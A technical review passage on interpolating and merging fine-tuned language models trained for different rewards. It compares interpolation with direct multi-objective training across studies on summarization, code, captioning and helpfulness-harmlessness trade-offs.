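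Interpolation can cause damage when parameters interact, as in the earlier example of a logit that is the product of two weights. Suppose both weights start at 1. One endpoint raises only the first weight to 3, and the other raises only the second to 3. Their deltas, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are sparse and orthogonal and have no sign conflict. Both endpoints have a logit of 3, but the midpoint has weights of (2, 2) and a logit of 4. The error comes from combining changes that never occurred together in training, and in a deep network it can spread through later layers.

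To look for such effects, Wu and colleagues compared models' activations at one layer on GSM8K prompts. They reduced the activations to two dimensions and estimated their density in each region. The average of two supervised models fell in a dense region between the two models, while the average of two RL models fell in an unstable transition region. This fits their explanation, but the two dimensions capture only about two-thirds of the variation.

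The DeepScaleR and DeepCoder merge suggests that merging can fail even when the two updates aren't nearly orthogonal. Both models had changed 18.5 percent of the weights, and in about nine-tenths of these the changes had the same sign. Unrelated updates would have the same sign about half the time.

Near-orthogonality does not guarantee failure either. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B on easy and moderately hard tasks in simulated apps. Their deltas had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.10, even though 65 percent of the changed parameters overlapped. To check whether LoRA alone explained this low similarity, McClendon also compared random adapters, which were less similar, and two stages of the same run, which were much more similar.

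McClendon's merged models completed about as many tasks as a model trained on both sets together. But the RL models all completed only 12 to 16 percent of the 168 test tasks, so the test could have missed substantial differences. A partial-credit measure ranked the merged models lower. McClendon also notes that earlier findings on cosine similarity conflict. In one study, raising it made merged models collapse, while another found it only weakly related to merging success.

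### What closeness to the starting model predicts

Ren and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence that smaller deltas can help. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, including mathematics, programming and following instructions, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, and merged the resulting models in pairs. With plain averaging, the supervised models lost 22 percent of their accuracy and the GRPO models lost 17 percent. With TIES, a merging method that discards small changes and resolves sign conflicts, the losses were 19 and 7 percent.

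These results conflict with Wu and colleagues' conclusion about RL, but the experiments differ in important ways. Ren and colleagues merged models trained from the same starting model for different tasks, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly merged published models that different developers had trained for the same subject. RL's advantage in Ren and colleagues' tests is also modest under plain averaging, the method closest to weight interpolation. Plain averaging cut the RL models' accuracy on logic puzzles from 85.2 to 37.8 percent.

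To separate the effect of distance from that of direction, Ren and colleagues also moved each model's weights by the same distance either toward a merged model or in a random direction. Random changes had little effect on either type of model. Moving toward the merged model clearly hurt the supervised models but not the RL models, so distance alone does not determine how much damage a weight change does.

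The distance between two endpoints can't exceed the sum of their deltas' norms, so small deltas keep the endpoints close together. This limits the interpolation error when the network's curvature is moderate along the path. But curvature can be high in the direction that separates the endpoints, and even a small absolute error can cancel a small gain from training.

The percentage of unchanged parameters predicts much less, since it depends on rounding and ignores interactions among the parameters that did change. A small KL divergence between each endpoint and the starting model shows that they behave similarly, but it doesn't show how models between the endpoints behave. The merging experiments here used tasks such as mathematics and programming rather than competing rewards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so they can't show how much closeness helps when two endpoints are trained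 to give different answers to the same prompt.

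## Experiments in which interpolation matched direct training

Rame and colleagues ran the first broad set of experiments comparing interpolation with direct training on competing rewards, and several later studies follow their procedure.

### The original experiments

Rame and colleagues started from the language model LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning had taught it to follow instructions. For each reward, they trained a LoRA adapter with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model's answers. The KL penalty strength was 0.05 for summarization and 0.2 for the other text tasks. Within each task, only the reward differed between runs. They then evaluated interpolated models with λ between 0 and 1.

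Summarization had the fullest comparison, with directly trained models at several values of μ. One reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. On the paper's area measure, where lower is better, interpolation did about 8 percent worse than direct training on Reuters news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and about 1 percent better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Each figure comes from one set of runs, so either difference could be due to chance.

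For technical questions, movie reviews and general assistance, Rame and colleagues trained only one model directly on each pair of rewards, at μ = 0.5. The interpolated curve passed through that model's scores. This supports a match with direct training at the midpoint, but they did not compare the rest of the curve with directly trained models.

Their image-captioning experiment is the only one that bears on all four standards. Its two rewards were the word-overlap measures BLEU1 and ROUGE, and the area was 0.140 for both methods. Apart from noise, both scores changed monotonically with λ, and neither fell below the straight line between the endpoints. The experiment also gives unusually direct evidence on calibration, because Rame and colleagues plotted the directly trained models' scores against μ, and the curves resembled those of the interpolated models plotted against λ.

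In captioning, interpolation closely but not exactly matched direct training. When Rame and colleagues also interpolated between each endpoint and the model trained directly at μ = 0.5, the front improved. If the original path had already contained every best compromise, any improvement from adding that model would have been noise.

Two experiments outside text gave opposite results:

- **Image generation.** The endpoints were copies of a 2.2-billion-parameter image generator, tuned to two models of aesthetic taste. Interpolation gave a better front than direct training. This is the experiment with the overshoot discussed earlier, in which a small share of the second endpoint raised both scores. The two tastes overlap, since training on the first alone also raised the second score.
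- **Locomotion.** A simulated humanoid earned reward for speed, minus a penalty for effort. One endpoint had no penalty and the other a full one, so an equal mixture of the rewards is simply a half penalty. The model trained with the half penalty did slightly better than the interpolated models.

Even where the fronts are equally good, interpolation needs fewer training runs. Rame and colleagues calculated the average reward for users whose preferences are spread evenly between the two objectives. Direct training needed many more than two runs to match interpolation on this average, because a user whose preference fell between two trained settings had to use the nearest model.

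### Doubling the training time

Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training, from two epochs to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captioning, and measured the front at several points during training. Interpolation worked at each of these points. It also worked in a separate captioning test where they trained every layer instead of keeping the image-processing part frozen.

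The test is too narrow to support their conclusion that a shared pretrained model is the only condition for interpolation to work. Four epochs of LoRA training under a KL penalty may not move the weights far, and they did not test how far the weights can move before interpolation breaks. In Horoi and colleagues' longer runs, most merging methods eventually got worse.

### Reconstructing a series of code models

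Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, tested interpolation on larger models with much longer training. They used RL to train models to solve competitive programming problems, and varied how strict the reward was. The most lenient reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters. Four other rewards raised this limit in steps to a million characters, and the strictest used every test. A slow program can pass on short inputs but run out of time on long ones.

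The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and working as an agent in a computer terminal. The reasoning-alone experiments were repeated with a 7-billion-parameter model. Within each setting, all runs started from the same model and used the same problems. Training updated all the weights, used no KL penalty and lasted 4,000 to 8,000 steps.

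Zheng and colleagues sorted the resulting programs into four groups: correct, too slow or using too much memory, wrong, and unreadable. The table gives the two main failure rates on hard problems for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 6,000 steps, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Tests used in training | Too slow or memory-hungry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 |
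| All tests | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

Models trained with stricter tests therefore wrote fewer slow programs but more wrong ones, and solved hardly any more problems. Interpolating between a lenient and a strict model had the same effect. As the strict model's share λ rose from 0 to 1, slow programs became steadily rarer and wrong ones more common, while the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat. This held in all three settings and at both model sizes, although the reasoning results were more scattered.

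When Zheng and colleagues plotted one failure rate against the other, the interpolated models fell on the same curve as all the separately trained models. This result is weaker than it seems because the four groups add up to 100 percent, so any model that solves the same share of problems and writes few unreadable programs must fall near that curve. Even models that took some layers from one endpoint and the rest from the other stayed on the curve, solving between 32.8 and 37.4 percent of the problems.

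The solve rate in the study did not drop between the endpoints, which supports the no-barrier standard, and the failure rates changed steadily, which supports the monotonicity standard. The study doesn't test calibration, because a strictness level is not a preference weight.

It is also not quite a comparison with direct training, because the models in the middle of the series were trained on tests of medium strictness, not on weighted sums of the two endpoint rewards. An extra run that gave partial credit for passing more of the tests comes closer, since that reward is mathematically the same as the average of all six. The resulting model landed on the same curve.

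The set of problems the models solve changes a lot with λ, even though the solve rate stays flat. Across all the values of λ tested, including some outside the range from 0 to 1, the models always solved 24.4 percent of the hard problems, never solved 28.5 percent, and solved the other 47.2 percent only at some values. An interpolated model can thus match its endpoints' average score and still fail on problems that one of them solves.

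Wu and colleagues found that averaging RL-trained mathematics models destroyed most of what training had added. Interpolation may have worked better for Zheng and colleagues because their endpoints came from one team and differed only in the reward. Their learning rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, about a twentieth of the typical RL rate mentioned earlier, may also have kept the endpoints close together. A low-dimensional difference between the endpoints doesn't explain the result, because the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10 to 19 percent of the squared weight difference in each layer, and the difference was spread almost evenly over the network.

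### Going past the endpoints

Zheng and colleagues also tried extrapolation, which sets λ below 0 or above 1. At λ = 1.5, the model is the strict endpoint plus half the difference from the lenient weights to the strict ones. The solve rate stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to 1.5, and the failure rates kept moving in the same directions. On the 141 problems that both the λ = 2 model and the strict endpoint solved, the λ = 2 model's correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average.

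Further out, the models often ran out of tokens before finishing, so more answers were unreadable and the solve rate fell. The usable range was narrower for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The range of λ that worked was even narrower in a second experiment with the smaller model. One endpoint was trained to succeed on a single attempt, and the other to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Interpolation traced a smooth curve between the two abilities, but at λ = −0.5 and λ = 1.5 the model was worse at both. The experiment included no models trained on a mixture of the two goals, so it shows only that the path is smooth, not whether interpolation matches direct training.

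### Replications with explicit preference weights

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) repeated the original design with LLaMA-2-7B, PPO and LoRA. They set λ = μ throughout, so their comparison tests calibration and the match with direct training together. One task traded helpfulness against safety at 11 preference weights, and two others had three objectives and 21 combinations of weights. They rescaled every reward to a 0-to-1 scale, then computed the μ-weighted sum for each model.

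| Task | Interpolation | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and safety | 0.750 | 0.709 |
| Summary quality, faithfulness and similarity to the source | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness and humor | 0.701 | 0.746 |

On these averages, interpolation wins once, roughly ties once and loses once. The scores behind the first row tell a different story.

| Weight μ on helpfulness | Interpolation | Direct training |
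|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.651 |
| 0.1 | 0.870 | 0.486 |
| 0.2 | 0.766 | 0.664 |
| 0.3 | 0.651 | 0.680 |
| 0.4 | 0.555 | 0.737 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.592 |
| 0.6 | 0.586 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | 0.684 | 0.690 |
| 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

At μ = 0, both methods train a model on safety alone, with the same algorithm and training settings, so they should score about the same. The gap of 0.31 therefore suggests that the direct run went badly. Direct training also did poorly at μ = 0.1 and 0.2. Interpolation's overall lead comes entirely from these three values of μ, since direct training scored higher at the other eight.

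Interpolation also does less well in the middle of the table than the average suggests. When helpfulness and safety are weighted equally, the even mixture scores 0.517 and the directly trained model scores 0.592. The helpfulness endpoint scores 0.984 on helpfulness, so its equally weighted score is at least 0.492, whatever its safety score. The even mixture therefore improves on that endpoint by at most 0.025.

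The near-tie on summaries has a similar problem. For a user who puts 0.8 of the weight on quality, none on faithfulness and 0.2 on similarity to the source, the interpolated model has a weighted score of 0.736 and the directly trained one only 0.458. But the quality endpoint scores 0.989 on quality, so its weighted score is at least 0.79. This user would do better with that endpoint than with either compromise, so λ = μ is miscalibrated here.

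Kong and colleagues estimated how much users lose by keeping λ = μ for every prompt. They generated answers at many values of λ and picked the best one for each prompt. This raised the weighted score by up to 13.1 percent for helpfulness and safety and up to 24.7 percent for summaries. The estimate overstates this loss, because some of the gain comes from choosing among many answers. On the two tasks with three objectives, even a user who cared about only one reward gained 4.4 or 7.8 percent, although that reward's own endpoint should already suit such a user best.

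Karouzos and Aletras found nearly equal hypervolumes on Qwen3.5-9B. This result also supports a match between interpolation and direct training for the front as a whole, but it does not show that they match when λ = μ.

There is less evidence for DPO. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Erdogan (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one on 6,000 pairs of answers compared for helpfulness and the other on 6,000 pairs compared for verbosity. Erdogan trained the direct model on all 12,000 pairs, which amounts to a single preference weight, so the experiment can compare interpolation with direct training at only one point. Erdogan scored the models' answers to 100 prompts. Helpfulness collapsed when Erdogan added the verbosity delta at up to five times its trained size, not during ordinary interpolation. The two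 deltas were nearly orthogonal in most layers, which is more evidence that orthogonality alone doesn't make averaging fail.

*PEO* also interpolates DPO models, but then extrapolates from the interpolated model. It claims to beat training on several objectives at once only after this extrapolation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpolation.

### Similar objectives, few seeds and weak yardsticks

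Nearly all these successes come from endpoints that share a starting model, a set of prompts and a training method, and differ only in the reward. In many cases the rewards were also fairly similar. The reward models that Rame and colleagues used for technical questions, movie reviews and assistance all measure whether an answer is adequate. In captioning, interpolation gained more over direct training when they paired ROUGE with BLEU4 than when they paired it with BLEU1, which is less similar to ROUGE. It fell behind direct training when they included sharply opposed rewards.

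The code rewards overlap even more, because a program that passes every test gets the top score on all six. For a harmful request, however, the answer that scores best on helpfulness may score worst on harmlessness. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that when endpoint models differ greatly, the merged model can do badly on every objective.

Most of the language-model scores came from the same reward models that had guided training, so a model that exploited their flaws would still score well. Rame and colleagues checked the fluency of interpolated news summaries with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model. Perplexity fell between the endpoints' values, so averaging had not garbled the text, but this measure can't show whether people would prefer the summaries. The code study has stronger evidence because Zheng and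 colleagues ran the programs. They also reran the slow ones with 100 times the time limit and had a language model check those that still failed. These checks reclassified 5 to 32 percent of the slow programs as wrong and barely changed the curve.

Few of the experiments measured chance variation where it matters most. Rame and colleagues trained two models per reward in captioning, and Zheng and colleagues used three seeds at three strictness levels. Kong and colleagues averaged interpolation over three seeds but ran direct training only once per preference, so their baseline was noisier than the method they were testing. They probably ran it only once because direct training took about 940 GPU-hours across the three tasks, compared with 152 for the endpoint models.

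Direct training can also fall short for reasons other than chance. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) used synthetic data with a known Pareto front and found that existing alignment methods consistently failed to reach it. One of the training sets it examines keeps only pairs of answers on which both rewards agree, so it contains no examples of a trade-off.

Rame and colleagues trained a model to locate objects in images, making three endpoints for small, medium and large objects. The equal average of the three performed about as well as direct training on all sizes. Direct training was a weak baseline here, however, because both models were only about as good as the starting model.

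## Experiments with conflicting objectives, where interpolation falls short

Most of the successes so far involved rewards that overlap. When rewards conflict, interpolation sometimes performs worse than direct training, but direct training often performs poorly on them too.

### Conflict in the data, the gradients and the weights

Two objectives conflict in the data when they favor different answers to the same prompt. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example from models trained directly on both objectives. Given a sexually explicit request, a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused. A model trained with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness declined to write anything explicit but offered a romantic scene instead. Training only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness does little to encourage that middle answer, so averaging the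 weights of two such models might not produce it either.

Objectives can also conflict in their gradients, the directions in weight space that raise each reward fastest. If two gradients have negative cosine similarity, a small step along one lowers the other's reward. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, measured these similarities while training models to be accurate, clear and brief. The similarities were mostly zero or above and moved toward zero during training, yet accuracy often fell while clarity and brevity improved.

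Objectives can disagree about answers without pulling a model's weights in opposite directions. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained one model on a set of preferences and another on the same preferences reversed, then subtracted the second model's weights from the first's. They did this for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the two resulting directions had a moderate positive cosine similarity.

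### Opposed rewards in captioning and image generation

Rame and colleagues report two cases of opposed rewards in which interpolation did worse than direct training. In image captioning, the outlier was METEOR, a measure of word overlap that also counts synonyms. Training on it worsened scores on the other measures. When they paired METEOR with BLEU1, direct training gave a better Pareto front than interpolation.

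One image-generation experiment added a third reward to two models of aesthetic taste. The new reward was a detector that estimates whether an image is safe by comparing it with a list of unsafe words. Training directly on all three rewards scored higher than interpolation. Part of the conflict came from a flaw in the detector, which favors low-quality images because it flags them less often. Adding the detector also raised the number of endpoints from two to three, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of conflict.

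Rame and colleagues also suggest that opposed rewards push the endpoints further apart, which could create a barrier. They tested neither this explanation nor the one about dissimilar curvatures discussed earlier. In both experiments they report only that direct training did better, which can happen even without a barrier.

### Merging neighboring helpfulness–harmlessness models

Tsoi and Dönmez tested interpolation on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. They used MODPO, a version of DPO that trains on pairs of answers ranked for one objective and adds the second through a reward model. They trained six models with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For target weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they averaged the parameters of the two nearest models equally and compared the result with a model trained at the target weight.

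The table gives average scores over 700 test items. Each cell lists reward (higher means more helpful), then cost (lower means less harmful). The last column is the plain average of the scores of the two models that were merged.

| Target μ on helpfulness | Direct training | Merged model | Average of the neighbors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −0.90 / −0.29 | −0.63 / −0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 1.41 / 4.37 | 1.71 / 3.96 |
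| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 3.51 / 8.09 | 3.45 / 7.84 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 5.09 / 10.86 | 5.14 / 10.81 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 6.81 / 12.42 | 7.14 / 12.48 |

Excluding the 0.5 target, where merging came closest, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost. Using the nearest of the six trained models instead gave gaps of 1.06 and 2.32. With the 0.5 target included, merging was closer on both scores, with average gaps of 0.90 in reward and 0.97 in cost, compared with 1.06 and 2.28 for the nearest trained model.

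The comparison with the nearest model also depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Every target lies exactly halfway between two trained weights, and Tsoi and Dönmez chose the lower one. Choosing the higher one would have changed the gaps to about 2.10 in reward and 0.78 in cost, again excluding the 0.5 target. Merging would still have the smaller gap when the two scores are averaged.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the merged and directly trained models included zero in five of the ten comparisons. The test detected no difference in those five, but this does not show that the models are equivalent. Each model had a single training seed, so the intervals reflect the choice of test items but not the variation between training runs.

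The size of a gap doesn't show which model is better. The largest reward gap, 2.06, is at the 0.9 target, where Tsoi and Dönmez write that merging "did not reach the directly trained model". In their table, however, the merged model has the higher reward, 6.81 against 4.75, and only a slightly worse cost. It therefore did not score below the directly trained model on helpfulness, as stated earlier, and this gap is not evidence against the quadratic model. The merged model is better on both scores at the 0.3 target and isn't worse on both at any target.

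Most of the mismatch seems to come from the directly trained models. Each merged model's scores are within 0.41 of the average of its neighbors' scores, while the directly trained models differ from their neighbors' average by up to 2.39 in reward and 2.67 in cost. The models trained at weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 are each worse on both scores than a model trained at a neighboring weight, which good training should avoid.

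Direct training looks even weaker compared with the two single-objective models. Eight of the nine models trained on a mixture fall below the straight line between those two, as do all five merged models. A developer could have done better than these 13 models by randomly choosing one of the single-objective models for each prompt. This comparison ignores how far each model drifted from the starting model, and the harmlessness-only model was trained with ordinary DPO rather than MODPO.

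The experiment is also an easy test of interpolation, because Tsoi and Dönmez averaged only models trained with similar weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. They did not average the helpfulness-only model with the harmlessness-only model, and they tested only midpoints, so their results can't show what happens along the whole path between opposed endpoints.

### Predicting whether two objectives will conflict

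In a separate experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez asked whether developers can tell before training that two objectives will require a trade-off. They tried two measurements:

- **Conflict rate.** This is the share of answer pairs in the training data for which the two objectives favor different answers, leaving out ties.
- **Score correlation.** The reference model writes one answer to each test prompt, and a reward model scores it on both objectives. The correlation between the two sets of scores shows whether answers that do well on one objective also do well on the other.

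They then used MODPO to train models at several weights, always with helpfulness as the first objective. Human annotators had scored the answers in the HelpSteer dataset, and GPT-4 had scored those in the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Second objective | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which they count both objectives as improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 0.03 | all |
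| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 0.07 | all |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 0.20 | two of five |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 0.23 | only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 0.77 | none |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 0.18 | none |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 0.16 | none |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 0.19 | none |

The measurements worked well on HelpSteer, where objectives that agreed in the data improved together and there was a clear trade-off between helpfulness and brevity. On UltraFeedback, the same measurements suggested that the objectives were compatible, but the second objective got worse at every weight.

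Long, repetitive answers explain much of that failure. Some of the UltraFeedback models averaged about 970 words per answer, and more than 95 percent of their answers repeated a four-token sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez had the same models answer again with a penalty on repetition. The average UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.14 for helpfulness and about 0.13 for the second objective, while the HelpSteer averages barely changed.

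The reference model also answered again under the new settings. Relative to its new scores, helpfulness and honesty improved together at every weight, as did helpfulness and instruction following, so both conflicts disappeared. Truthfulness remained below the reference. But the repetition penalty changed the wording and content of the answers, and the same reward model scored them both times, so the higher scores could reflect better answers, a scoring bias against repetition, or both.

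Selecting only conflicting data had a similar effect on length. Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the instruction-following reward model using only pairs on which the two objectives disagreed. At the lowest weight on helpfulness, the average answer shrank from 714 words to 212. Instruction following rose slightly above the reference and helpfulness fell slightly below it, which is close to a trade-off. This subset was much smaller than the full dataset, so disagreement may not be the only cause.

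All these models came from direct training. The measurements may help a developer decide whether users need a dial, but the experiment doesn't show that they predict interpolation error. Tsoi and Dönmez merged models only for helpfulness and harmlessness, and did not report either measurement for that pair.

### Evaluators that disagree about the winner

Whether interpolation appears to win can also depend on the evaluator. Liang and colleagues compared a merge of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model against Safe-RLHF, which trains one model to be as helpful as possible while limiting harm. They scored the answers with specialized preference models and with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. Each cell gives the helpfulness score, then the harmlessness score, and higher is better for both.

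| Starting model and evaluator | Interpolation | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference models | 0.456 / 4.757 | 0.936 / 5.041 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o | 5.552 / 8.646 | 5.360 / 7.483 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference models | 1.814 / 5.573 | 1.577 / 5.444 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o | 5.810 / 8.604 | 5.936 / 8.436 |
| Mistral-7B, preference models | −1.805 / 2.900 | −3.688 / 1.692 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-4o | 4.897 / 8.697 | 3.402 / 8.467 |

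For the smallest model, interpolation loses to Safe-RLHF on both scores according to the preference models and wins on both according to GPT-4o. For Llama-3.1-8B, interpolation's lead in helpfulness disappears under GPT-4o. Only the Mistral result is the same with both evaluators. These results show that interpolation can compete with a method designed for conflicting objectives. But Safe-RLHF adjusts the balance between objectives during training, so the comparison doesn't test whether interpolation follows the same front as direct training at fixed values of μ.

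### Interference during direct training

Lu and Jiang studied how conflicting objectives affect direct training. They trained three small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity, combining the rewards in ten ways. They counted a run as suffering interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. Of the 30 runs, 19 suffered interference, and 18 of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models. Under the same procedure, Qwen3-1.7B-Base usually improved on all three objectives.

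To rule out ordinary instability, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone. By the end of training, 53.5 percent of its answers were correct when it was trained only for accuracy, compared with 35.9 percent when it was trained on an equal mix of the three rewards.

Some of that loss in accuracy may be a trade-off the reward encouraged. The model trained on the mix scored higher on clarity, 0.992 against 0.893, and its answers averaged 113 tokens instead of 505, so its total reward was probably higher despite the lower accuracy. The brevity reward also encouraged ever shorter answers, because it compared each answer with the average length of earlier answers in the same run.

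Lu and Jiang derive a rule for when one step of direct training lowers an objective. A small KL-regularized step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηs), where s = Σμ_jr_j is the combined reward and η is the step size. Objective i then changes by approximately

η · average over prompts of Cov(r_i, s)

The covariance is taken over the model's possible answers to the same prompt. For the first of two equally weighted rewards, it equals ½[Var(r₁) + Cov(r₁, r₂)]. Suppose the first reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, the second has one of 0.4, and their correlation is −0.5. Then Var(r₁) is 0.01 and Cov(r₁, r₂) is −0.02, so the sum is negative and the first reward falls. A reward that varies little between answers can therefore fall despite having equal weight, if it is negatively correlated with the other reward.

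Under this rule, the score correlation that Tsoi and Dönmez used has a weakness because it compares answers to different prompts. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt score (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9), and two answers to a hard prompt score (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). The correlation across all four answers is 0.96 because both objectives score higher on the easy prompt. But within each prompt, the answer that scores higher on one objective scores lower on the other. Such differences between prompts could also have contributed to the misleadingly high correlations on UltraFeedback.

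The covariance rule describes only one step at a time and doesn't explain every decline. In the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though it had a negative covariance with the combined reward on almost no prompts. The experiments are also weak evidence about safety, because in a test with a safety dataset, harmlessness was already 0.999 before training and had little room to change.

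Other experiments found similar problems when training on helpfulness and harmlessness or safety together. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on one objective or both. On the tests that at least one single-objective model judged correctly, the jointly trained models were right an average of only 57 percent of the time for helpfulness and 62 percent for harmlessness. This comparison is demanding because a joint model has to match whichever single-objective model is right.

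They also found that nearly half of the neurons associated with helpfulness and harmlessness were shared. Copying these neurons' activations from the two single-objective models into the joint model pushed its judgments in opposite directions. A single network can therefore have trouble representing both objectives even without weight merging.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), training AI agents with DPO usually improved either safety or helpfulness and made the other worse. Even training on both objectives at once produced no model that was good at both, although the training data included examples from GPT-5.1, which was both safe and helpful. The paper leaves open whether DPO, too little data or the objectives themselves caused this.

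Comparing interpolation with direct training therefore measures only the difference between how far each falls short of the best possible compromise. If interpolation does worse, it falls short by at least that difference.

Training a separate model for each objective avoids interference between objectives, but it can produce useless endpoints. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, the model trained only for brevity gave answers of about two tokens and got none of the problems right. They did not merge their models, but averaging in such an endpoint could easily reduce accuracy.

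### Harmless and harmful bends in the curve

A curve that isn't monotone doesn't always indicate a failure of interpolation. Let λ be the share of the endpoint trained for a reward, and let G be that endpoint's lead over the other endpoint on the reward. The reward along the path can be written as a straight line plus a deviation D:

R(λ) = R(0) + λG + D(λ)

The reward's slope is G + D′(λ), so the reward keeps rising as long as the deviation never falls faster than G. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses a similar condition to prove that accuracy rises steadily as interpolation moves from an ordinary chat model to a reasoning model.

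In the quadratic model, D(λ) = λ(1 − λ)G, and its slope at λ = 1 is −G. Even a small disturbance can therefore make a reward peak just before its own endpoint, which is the harmless overshoot described earlier.

Plotting the weighted reward against the preference weight can also produce a dip when there is no barrier. Suppose each endpoint scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and both rewards change linearly between them. With λ = μ, the user's weighted reward is μ² + (1 − μ)², which falls from 1 to 0.5 and then rises back to 1. The helpfulness–safety sweep by Kong and colleagues has this shape, so its dip alone doesn't show a barrier.

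Generation problems can also distort a trade-off curve. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models to be both helpful and brief, and limited training examples to 512 tokens. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced the helpfulness score from 0.660 to 0.624, while average answer length rose from 182 to 536 words and the share of answers with repeated sequences rose from 45 to 88 percent. With a 2,048-token limit and a penalty on repetition during generation, the helpfulness score rose with each increase in the weight.

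When two objectives nearly coincide, it may hardly matter which one gets more weight. In the models trained for helpfulness and correctness, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8 lowered the helpfulness score from 0.702 to 0.668, and correctness fell too. All these models scored above the reference on both objectives, so a developer could use the one trained with a helpfulness weight of 0.1 for every user.

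A bend is harmful when it leaves a user with a model that is worse on both objectives than another available model. Three of the models trained directly for helpfulness and harmlessness had this problem. Merging avoided it. In the sequence of six original models and the five merges between them, helpfulness rose and harmlessness fell at every step, even though most of these models lay below the straight line between the single-objective endpoints.

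A dial can also have a range where turning it should have no effect. *SLIM* (2026) uses scores measured on a grid of mixtures to predict the best shares for merging several specialist models. Its objective combines safety with four other abilities, and the table gives the safety weight as a share of the total weight.

| Preference weight on safety | Best share of the safety model, Gemma-2-9B | Best share of the safety model, Llama-3.1-8B |
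|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.11 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Llama, a user who gives safety 11 percent of the total weight should leave the safety model out of the merge. In the quadratic model with two endpoints, by contrast, the best merge includes some of every endpoint that has a positive preference weight. Setting λ = μ would include too much of the safety model for this user and too little for one who gives safety 20 percent. Choosing λ from measured scores would correct both errors if the predictions hold when someone builds and tests the merges.

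## Experiments in which behavior is lost partway between two models

A model interpolated between two others sometimes scores below both, or lacks a behavior that one or both have. One possible cause is a barrier, where averaging the weights damages the network's computation and makes its predictions worse. The other is a threshold effect, where the model's probabilities change smoothly along the path between the two models, but its visible behavior switches suddenly because it generates one token at a time and a small change in probabilities can change which token is selected.

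### How much training two runs must share

The standard test for barriers comes from research on image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to completion on the same data, varying only the order of the images and the random alterations made to them. They then averaged the copies' weights at 30 evenly spaced values of λ. They counted the copies as connected if the highest error on the path was less than 2 percentage points above the mean of the two copies' errors.

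With k = 0, both copies start from the same random weights. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the error rose by less than a percentage point along the path between the trained copies. In the four larger networks, it rose to the level of random guessing. For these networks, the error along the path stayed low only if the copies had shared the early part of training.

| Network | Dataset | Share of training needed before the split |
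|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photo collection) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

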